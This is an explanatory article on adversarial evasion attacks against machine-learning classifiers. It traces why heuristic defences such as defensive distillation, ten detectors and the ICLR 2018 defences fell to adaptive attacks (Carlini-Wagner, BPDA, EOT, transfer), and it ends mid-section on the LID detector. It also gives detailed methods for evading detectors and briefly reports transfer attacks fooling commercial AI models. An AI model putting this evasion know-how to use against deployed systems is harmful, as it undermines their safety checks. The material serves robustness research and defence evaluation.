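# Evasion attacks on classifiers: why heuristic defences fail against adaptive attacks, and what this means for quantum classifiers

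## What evasion attacks, defences and adaptive attacks are

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a spammer might misspell the words a filter looks for, or a researcher might change the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see until an image classifier labels it "ostrich". The altered input is called an adversarial example.

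A certified defence against such attacks comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance of the input alters the label. A heuristic defence has no such proof and rests on a plausible idea and a set of tests. Heuristic defences have a poor record. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly show most defence papers to be incorrect, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly. Since about 2020, physicists have asked whether classifiers that run on quantum computers are also vulnerable to these attacks, and whether quantum effects might help protect them.

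### Classifiers, losses and threat models

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ (its weights) to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a wrong label scores higher than the true label $y$.

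Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gives, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, how fast the loss rises or falls as that value increases.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example $x'$ as an input that is close to an original $x$ but that the classifier gives a label different from the true label of $x$. The distance between them is usually measured with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values have changed. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest distance the attacker is allowed.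 The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale used to store images, this lets the attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. Malware attackers want malicious programs labelled harmless, since nobody gains from the reverse. The two standard cases for knowledge are the white-box attacker, who has the whole model including its weights, and the black-box attacker, who can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Attacks must also stay within the threat model, so one that exceeds the budget may be interesting but does not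 break the defence.

Norm budgets suit images better than they suit most real threats. For example, a malicious file with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it still runs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but defend the budgets as a well-defined place to start. They argue that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

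### From spam filters to neural networks

The problem is older than deep learning. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied evasion mainly in the context of spam filters, which spammers try to evade by disguising telltale words or adding words from legitimate mail. This work dealt mainly with linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold.

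*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, extended the idea to any classifier with a usable gradient. Its main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting about a hundred keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attack only added keywords, using gradient descent on the detector's score to choose them. Adding five to ten was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier.

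Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found them for every neural network and image they tested. Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. A classifier still labelled 51 percent of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hard for a person to read, but it labelled none correctly after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large.

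### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows where the leverage comes from. Its score is $w^\top x + b$, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may move each value by at most $\epsilon$. The best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

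$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew attention to the factor $n$. The largest change to any one value stays at $\epsilon$ however many values there are, while the effect on the score keeps growing with their number. For a CIFAR-10 image, $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$, so an invisible change can shift the score by about 96 times the mean absolute weight. If the signs were random instead, most of the pushes would cancel. The typical shift would be $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7, times the root-mean-square weight, which is some 55 times less when the weights are all of similar size.

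Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this arithmetic with a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model had an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the weights, raised the error rate to 99 percent. People can still read the shifted digits easily.

### The one-step attack and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a straight slope around $x$ and takes one full-sized step up it:

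$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack costs a single gradient computation. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87 percent on CIFAR-10.

One step is a crude way to climb a curved surface, because the slope at $x$ may be a bad guide to the slope a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

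$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each value. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 climbs through 102, 104 and 106 to 108 if the gradient keeps its sign, and the projection cancels every step after that. If the sign flips on the way, the value moves back down. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget, and often run the attack several times from different points.

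PGD does not necessarily find the worst change available. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results are decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case on the networks they trained, but they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. Another defence may also have a very different loss surface.

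### Adaptive attacks, and why a test gives only an upper bound

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then patch the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to design a new one.

Running PGD with its default settings is not an adaptive attack. Researchers tuned those settings on earlier models, and a new defence may stop the attack without making the model robust. The most common cause is gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attacker but the adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive attacker finds and works around the obstacle, for instance by using a smooth approximation for a step that has no gradient (BPDA) or by averaging over a defence's random choices (EOT).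 Hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017. By 2020 nearly all did, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), though many of those attacks were still too weak.

Testing a classifier with an attack that keeps to the budget can overestimate its robust accuracy but never underestimate it. The true robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs for which *no* change within the budget produces a wrong label. An attack tries only one or a few changes on each input. If any of them succeeds, the input is certainly vulnerable, but if they all fail, the input may still be vulnerable to a change the attack didn't try. In the extreme case, an attack that did nothing would give a measured robust accuracy equal to the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

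In the PDF experiments, plain gradient descent had little success against neural networks, which made them look much safer than support vector machines. The networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that drew each file's keyword counts towards those of legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow, and far more files got past the same networks.

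The same reasoning governs how to combine several attacks. Imagine 100 images, all classified correctly when left alone, and three attacks that succeed on different ones:

| Images | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 25 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 15 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
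| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Still correct** | **60** | **55** | **50** | **35** |

An attacker can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works, which leaves a robust accuracy of 35 percent. A paper that listed the three results separately would show 60, 55 and 50 percent, and a reader might mistake 50 for the robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues therefore advise authors to take the best attack for each image before averaging. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that now serves as the usual first test, computes robust accuracy this way. Even 35 percent is an upper bound, since a fourth attack might lower it, and only a proof can give a lower bound.

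### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Security practitioners have long doubted that criminals attack this way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker has to get past several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques.

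Apruzzese and colleagues also base their argument on the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing. Most research papers count queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. However, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove the answer to the question in their title. An incident database is also unlikely to record an evasion that nobody noticed.

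Other papers make this point about particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see nor query network intrusion detection systems, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another too tightly for an attacker to change them freely. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks succeed less often against commercial cloud services than the rates of over 95 percent in the research literature suggest.

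One argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything about the system except a small key (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers. They say a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and queries reveal nothing about it. A model's weights meet neither condition, since replacing them means retraining the model and every answer reveals something about them. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

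Attackers who cannot see the target can also use transfer, because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. They train a substitute, attack it, and send the result to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples transferred between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on entirely different images. Among six small digit classifiers, the second model mislabelled from 2 to 87 percent of the examples made for the first. In the PDF experiments, a substitute trained on only 100 files, with labels obtained by querying the target, worked almost as well as full knowledge. The cause of transfer is less certain. West, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, relay the conjecture that separately trained networks learn the same informative but fragile patterns in the data.

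Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, agree that gradient attacks are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but looked for a case where they would be. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and route it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and the live service ran the same weights, so the supposedly hidden model was open to a white-box attack. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled it in 90 percent of cases, which could send a malicious document to a scanner built for another file type. Google has since deployed a defence, and a well-resourced attacker must now change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The defence makes attacks harder, which Apruzzese and colleagues would count as a gain, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

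The objection is strongest as advice about where a company should spend its money. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly argues that papers that invoke security should tie their threat model to a real system. The objection is much weaker when a defence is claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, because a successful white-box attack refutes that claim whether or not any criminal would bother. Worst-case behaviour also matters when no criminal is involved. As Carlini and colleagues note, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

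### Quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier does the same job as a classical one, and West and colleagues divide it into encoding, a trained circuit and measurement. It runs on qubits. A qubit's state $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ combines two basic states, and measuring it yields 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. Encoding turns the input into a state of many qubits. Amplitude encoding stores the input values in the $2^n$ coefficients of an $n$-qubit state, so 12 qubits could hold the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but the circuit that prepares such a state can grow exponentially deep as qubits are added. Phase encoding stores each value as the rotation angle of its own qubit, which keeps the circuit short but would need 3,072 qubits for the same image. The trained circuit then alternates layers of single-qubit rotations with gates that entangle pairs of qubits.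 The rotation angles correspond to a neural network's weights, and a classical computer adjusts them during training. Each run of the circuit, called a shot, ends with a measurement that gives a random 0 or 1, and the average over many shots gives the score that determines the label. An attacker can alter the image before encoding, as with a classical model, or perturb the quantum state directly if the input is itself a quantum state.

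## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015 to 2017

In 2016 defensive distillation had some of the best test results of any defence against evasion attacks. It adapts distillation, a way of compressing a large neural network by training a smaller one to reproduce its outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. (The "distillation defences" in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) have a different purpose, which is to stop others from copying a model through distillation.)

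### How defensive distillation works

The last step in most neural-network classifiers is the softmax, which turns the scores for the classes, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with an adjustable temperature $T$. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks use $T = 1$, and a higher temperature draws the probabilities together. For example, two logits that differ by 5 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007 at $T = 1$, but 0.51 and 0.49 at $T = 100$. The defender then takes four steps:

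1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities, called soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new images.

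Papernot and colleagues expected this to help for two reasons. Soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other, which should keep the second network from overfitting the training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature was set back to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

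The researchers tested distillation against an attack called JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it alter up to 112 input values. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, distillation at $T = 100$ cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 percent. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89 to 5.11 percent. Accuracy on unaltered inputs changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with the one-step attack FGSM, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88 percent to under 1.5 percent.

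Both tests used attacks that existed before the defence. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that distillation could still be vulnerable to attacks they had not tried, and left those to future work, but they wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race". They considered the existing attacks close to optimal against any model, and thought it unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

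### Why the gradients vanished

The sensitivity argument holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network needs a gap between logits that is 100 times larger to express the same confidence. Suppose that an ordinary network separates "7" from "1" by 5:

| Network | Gap between logits | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $T = 1$ | 5 | 0.007 |
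| Distilled, during training, $T = 100$ | 500 | 0.007 |
| Distilled, in use, $T = 1$ | 500 | about $10^{-217}$ |

The smallest positive number that fits in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the last probability as exactly 0 and the probability of "7" as exactly 1. With two classes, the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$. This is also exactly 0, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in.

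Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by measuring a network's logits. Their absolute values summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it. Papernot and colleagues had seen the effect in their own data, where 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ without distillation, and 7,908 did with distillation at $T = 100$. They took this as a sign that the classifier had become smoother. However, an extremely confident classifier also produces a gradient of zero, even if the decision boundary is as close to the inputs as before.

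Carlini and Wagner made a one-line repair, dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax when they computed gradients, which brought the values back into a usable range. With two other small changes to JSMA, they got the label they wanted on 96.4 percent of MNIST images by changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on an undefended network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones. FGSM still failed after the same division, and they said they could not explain why.

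### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a general attack that needs no knowledge of the temperature. PGD fixes a budget and raises the loss as far as it can within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier return a chosen target label $t$. Its $\ell_2$ version minimises

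$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as any other class has a higher logit than the target. The constant $c$ balances the two, and a binary search sets it: if $c$ is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the search rushes to change the label and ends up further from the original than necessary. The number $\kappa$ is the margin by which the target has to win. At $\kappa = 0$ the search can stop as soon as the label flips. A change of variables, $x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 whatever value $w$ takes.

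The choice of $f$ defeats distillation. In the example above, the computer stores the probability of "1" as 0 until the gap has shrunk from 500 to about 104, so an attack based on that probability cannot detect any progress until then. In contrast, $f$ starts at 500 and falls with every step that narrows the gap.

Working with logits also helps against ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example. But the slope of the target's probability grew about 500,000-fold over the same stretch, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. They compared seven candidates for $f$ on an undefended MNIST network. With the hardest target labels and the change of variables above, three of the candidates based on probabilities succeeded 17 to 24 percent of the time, while both candidates based on logits always succeeded.

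On distilled networks trained at temperature $T = 100$, the attack succeeded on every image, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in all three norms. Distillation made the attacker's changes somewhat larger. With randomly chosen targets, the mean $\ell_2$ distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The mean $\ell_\infty$ distance on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.023, below today's usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Papernot and colleagues had found that raising $T$ from 1 to 100 cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 91 percent to 0.45 percent, but the distance that the new attack needed was uncorrelated with $T$ (a coefficient of −0.05).

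Other attacks got past the defence without using its gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained an undefended substitute and ran FGSM on it. The resulting images fooled distilled networks at every temperature tested, although FGSM failed when run directly on those networks. Papernot and colleagues called this kind of failure gradient masking, a category that later work divided more finely. Carlini and Wagner also used transfer, with a large $\kappa$ so that the substitute misclassified the images by a wide margin. At $\kappa = 40$, practically all of the images also fooled the distilled network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that uses only the final label and also broke the defence.

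Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade their defence because it destroyed gradients instead of reducing the model's errors. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for uncertain inputs, but tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the original method as a defence, with the warning that it is insufficient alone.

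### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Since nobody could reliably classify adversarial examples, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten proposed detectors from seven papers.

Three of the ten detectors train a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. One adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, and another trains a separate network on the images. The third, from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), attaches a small network to the classifier's inner layers. Three other detectors use principal component analysis, which describes each image by its position along a series of directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Two compare inputs statistically with natural images. Of the remaining two, one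 switches off random units in the network and the other blurs the image slightly. Both rely on the classification of adversarial examples changing more easily than that of natural images.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The detector on inner layers caught 99 percent of examples from FGSM and JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and also rejected 28 percent of natural images.

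One of the detectors based on principal components depended on a quirk of MNIST. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last components, along which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference on MNIST to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The attacks had been changing these pixels, so an attacker can evade the detector by leaving them alone. On CIFAR-10, where images fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no difference to detect.

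### Adding the detector to the objective

An attacker who knows the detector can treat "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. Suppose the detector gives a score $D(x)$ that is positive when it rejects an image. Carlini and Wagner combined this with the logits $Z(x)_i$ of the $N$ real classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N, \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

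If the highest logit is 10 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 15, which is the highest value, so the image counts as detected. If the score is −0.5, the extra class gets only 5, so the image is assigned to a real class. Running the ordinary attack on $G$ with a real class as the target therefore produces an image that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The formula keeps the extra score on the same scale as the logits, for the same reason that the original attack avoids probabilities.

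The cost to the attacker is the extra distance the images have to move. These are the mean $\ell_2$ distances for some of the detectors:

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
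| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detectors that use a second network added very little protection. The attack succeeded every time against the first two, and the images it produced to fool the third still looked unchanged.

The two detectors that were hardest to evade, kernel density and dropout, both come from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). The kernel density detector compares an image's activity in the network's last hidden layer with that of training images with the same label, and rejects the image if the two are too far apart. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that stays positive until the image looks more typical than half the training set. On MNIST this nearly doubled the distance from the original image, and people could begin to notice the changes. On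 CIFAR-10 the attacker needed no special effort, because 80 percent of ordinary adversarial examples already looked more typical than the images they came from.

The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times with different random units switched off and rejects an image if the outputs disagree too much. It caught 95 percent of the Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 when the attack did not account for it. The first adaptive attack included the disagreement score in $G$, but the detector still caught 60 percent. The score depends on the softmax probabilities, so the attack had run into the scaling problem again. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the objective and instead minimised the sum of the logit losses over a fixed set of networks with random units switched off. This is an early form of averaging over a defence's random choices (EOT). If all these networks return the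 target label, their outputs agree and the detector does not reject the image. The new attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

On CIFAR-10, dropout increased the distance needed for evasion more than any other detector, by about fivefold, though the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. They also call its MNIST distance the largest of any defence, but their own figure for kernel density is slightly higher. If they had stopped after the first adaptive attack, they would have reported that the dropout detector worked more often than not.

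Theory also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for changes up to $\epsilon$ could build a robust classifier for changes up to $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the defender searches all points within $\epsilon/2$ of the result for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label. The search succeeds because the original image is such a point. Any point it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where a robust detector accepts only inputs that are classified correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check published results. For 12 of 14 detectors, Tramèr found that the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than any known.

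### What the defences removed

Distillation and the detectors both targeted side effects of the attacks then in use. Those attacks followed the slope of the softmax, changed blank pixels at the edge of a digit, or stopped so close to the decision boundary that a blur could restore the right label. An image can be misclassified without any of these, and an attacker who knows about the defence can avoid them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer can evade any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. For example, when Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector with an extra class using images built on a separately trained copy, without access to the real detector, 98 percent got through. Transfer also works on much larger models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*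 (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on public image encoders and fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

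## Nine defences at ICLR 2018 and their hidden gradients

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted thirteen papers on defences against adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues tested the nine that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, the defect that had made defensive distillation look strong. The researchers circumvented six of these seven completely and the other partly, under each paper's own threat model.

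The inventors of these defences took evaluation seriously, and most of the papers devoted about half their length to it. But their tests mostly relied on gradients that the defences had spoiled. The table compares the accuracy that the papers reported under attack with the accuracy under the new attacks, both in percent. A budget of 0.031 is the familiar 8/255, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

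| Defence | Images | Budget | Claimed | After new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 (normalised $\ell_2$) | over 60 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | detection score only | 2 |
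| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | one-step tests only | 0 (later corrected) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$ per pixel) | 96 | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | about 50 | not lowered |
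| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 16 | not lowered |

### Three kinds of gradient masking

Software computes a gradient with the chain rule. It works backwards from the loss to the input and multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in between, so one bad step can spoil the whole product. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways in which this happens, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same division:

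- Shattered gradients occur when a step has no derivative, or one that is zero or wrong. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, has this effect.
- Stochastic gradients occur when the defence makes random choices. Random resizing gives the classifier a slightly different image on every run, so a gradient from one run may mislead the attacker about the next.
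- Exploding or vanishing gradients occur when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN do. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 190-million-fold. (Some quantum defences aim for vanishing gradients on purpose.)

### Rounding, and how BPDA gets past it

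Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, in the hope of wiping out small changes. Write $g$ for the rounding and $f$ for the loss of the classifier behind it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) = f'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x).$$

The graph of $g$ is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so the product is zero however sensitive the classifier is to the pixel, and PGD does not move from its starting point.

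Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards, which keeps the loss correct. On the way back, it replaces $g'$ with the derivative of a smooth function that resembles $g$. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.05, so the identity function $h(x) = x$ is a fair likeness. Its derivative is 1, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) \approx f'(g(x)).$$

For example, a pixel value of 0.42 rounds to 0.4. If $f'(0.4) = 3$, the true gradient is 0 but the BPDA gradient is 3, so the attacker raises the value in steps of 0.01. The classifier's input stays at 0.4 when the pixel value is 0.43 or 0.44, but 0.45 rounds to 0.5. Raising the pixel value by 0.03 therefore raises the classifier's input by 0.1.

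A value that starts at 0.40 can't reach the next jump within a budget of 0.031, so changing it has no effect after rounding. But if the pixel values are evenly spread, about 31 percent of them can reach a jump, and each of those then moves by 0.1. The average change after rounding is therefore 0.031, the same as without the defence. A slope of 1 is right on average across the thousands of pixels in an image, even though it is wrong for almost every individual pixel.

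The identity only works as a stand-in for a step whose output resembles its input, so thermometer encoding needs a different one. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) started from Goodfellow's argument that classifiers are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and tried to break that linearity. With ten levels, the encoding replaces a pixel value $x$ with ten digits, the $k$-th of which is 1 if $x > k/10$ and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The digits do not change as $x$ moves from 0.61 to 0.69, so the gradient is zero there.

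Athalye and colleagues used $\max(x - k/10,\, 0)$ as a stand-in for the $k$-th digit. For a pixel value of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding them up recovers the true encoding. Each non-zero entry has slope 1, so the attacker can tell which way to move the pixel. The attack cut accuracy to 1 percent at half the usual budget and to 0 percent at the full budget.

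Buckman and colleagues also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. They reported 80 percent accuracy against their own attack, which worked directly on the digits. BPDA reduced this to 30 percent, whereas adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50 percent. Adding the encoding made the classifier less robust because it had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

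The input transformations were five ways of altering a photograph before classification. Cropping and rescaling is random but has usable gradients. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels are not random but involve rounding, and BPDA with the identity function got past both. The last two are random and have no usable gradient. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The researchers had to combine BPDA with averaging over the random choices to attack these two. They made the classifier return any label they chose every time.

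### A detector with a misleading gradient

A gradient can also be useless when the software computes it without any trouble. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector based on how an input's neighbours are spread around it. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid it takes in eight times as many. LID uses this growth to estimate the dimension of the data around a point:

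$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\log r_k(x) - \log r_i(x)\big)},$$

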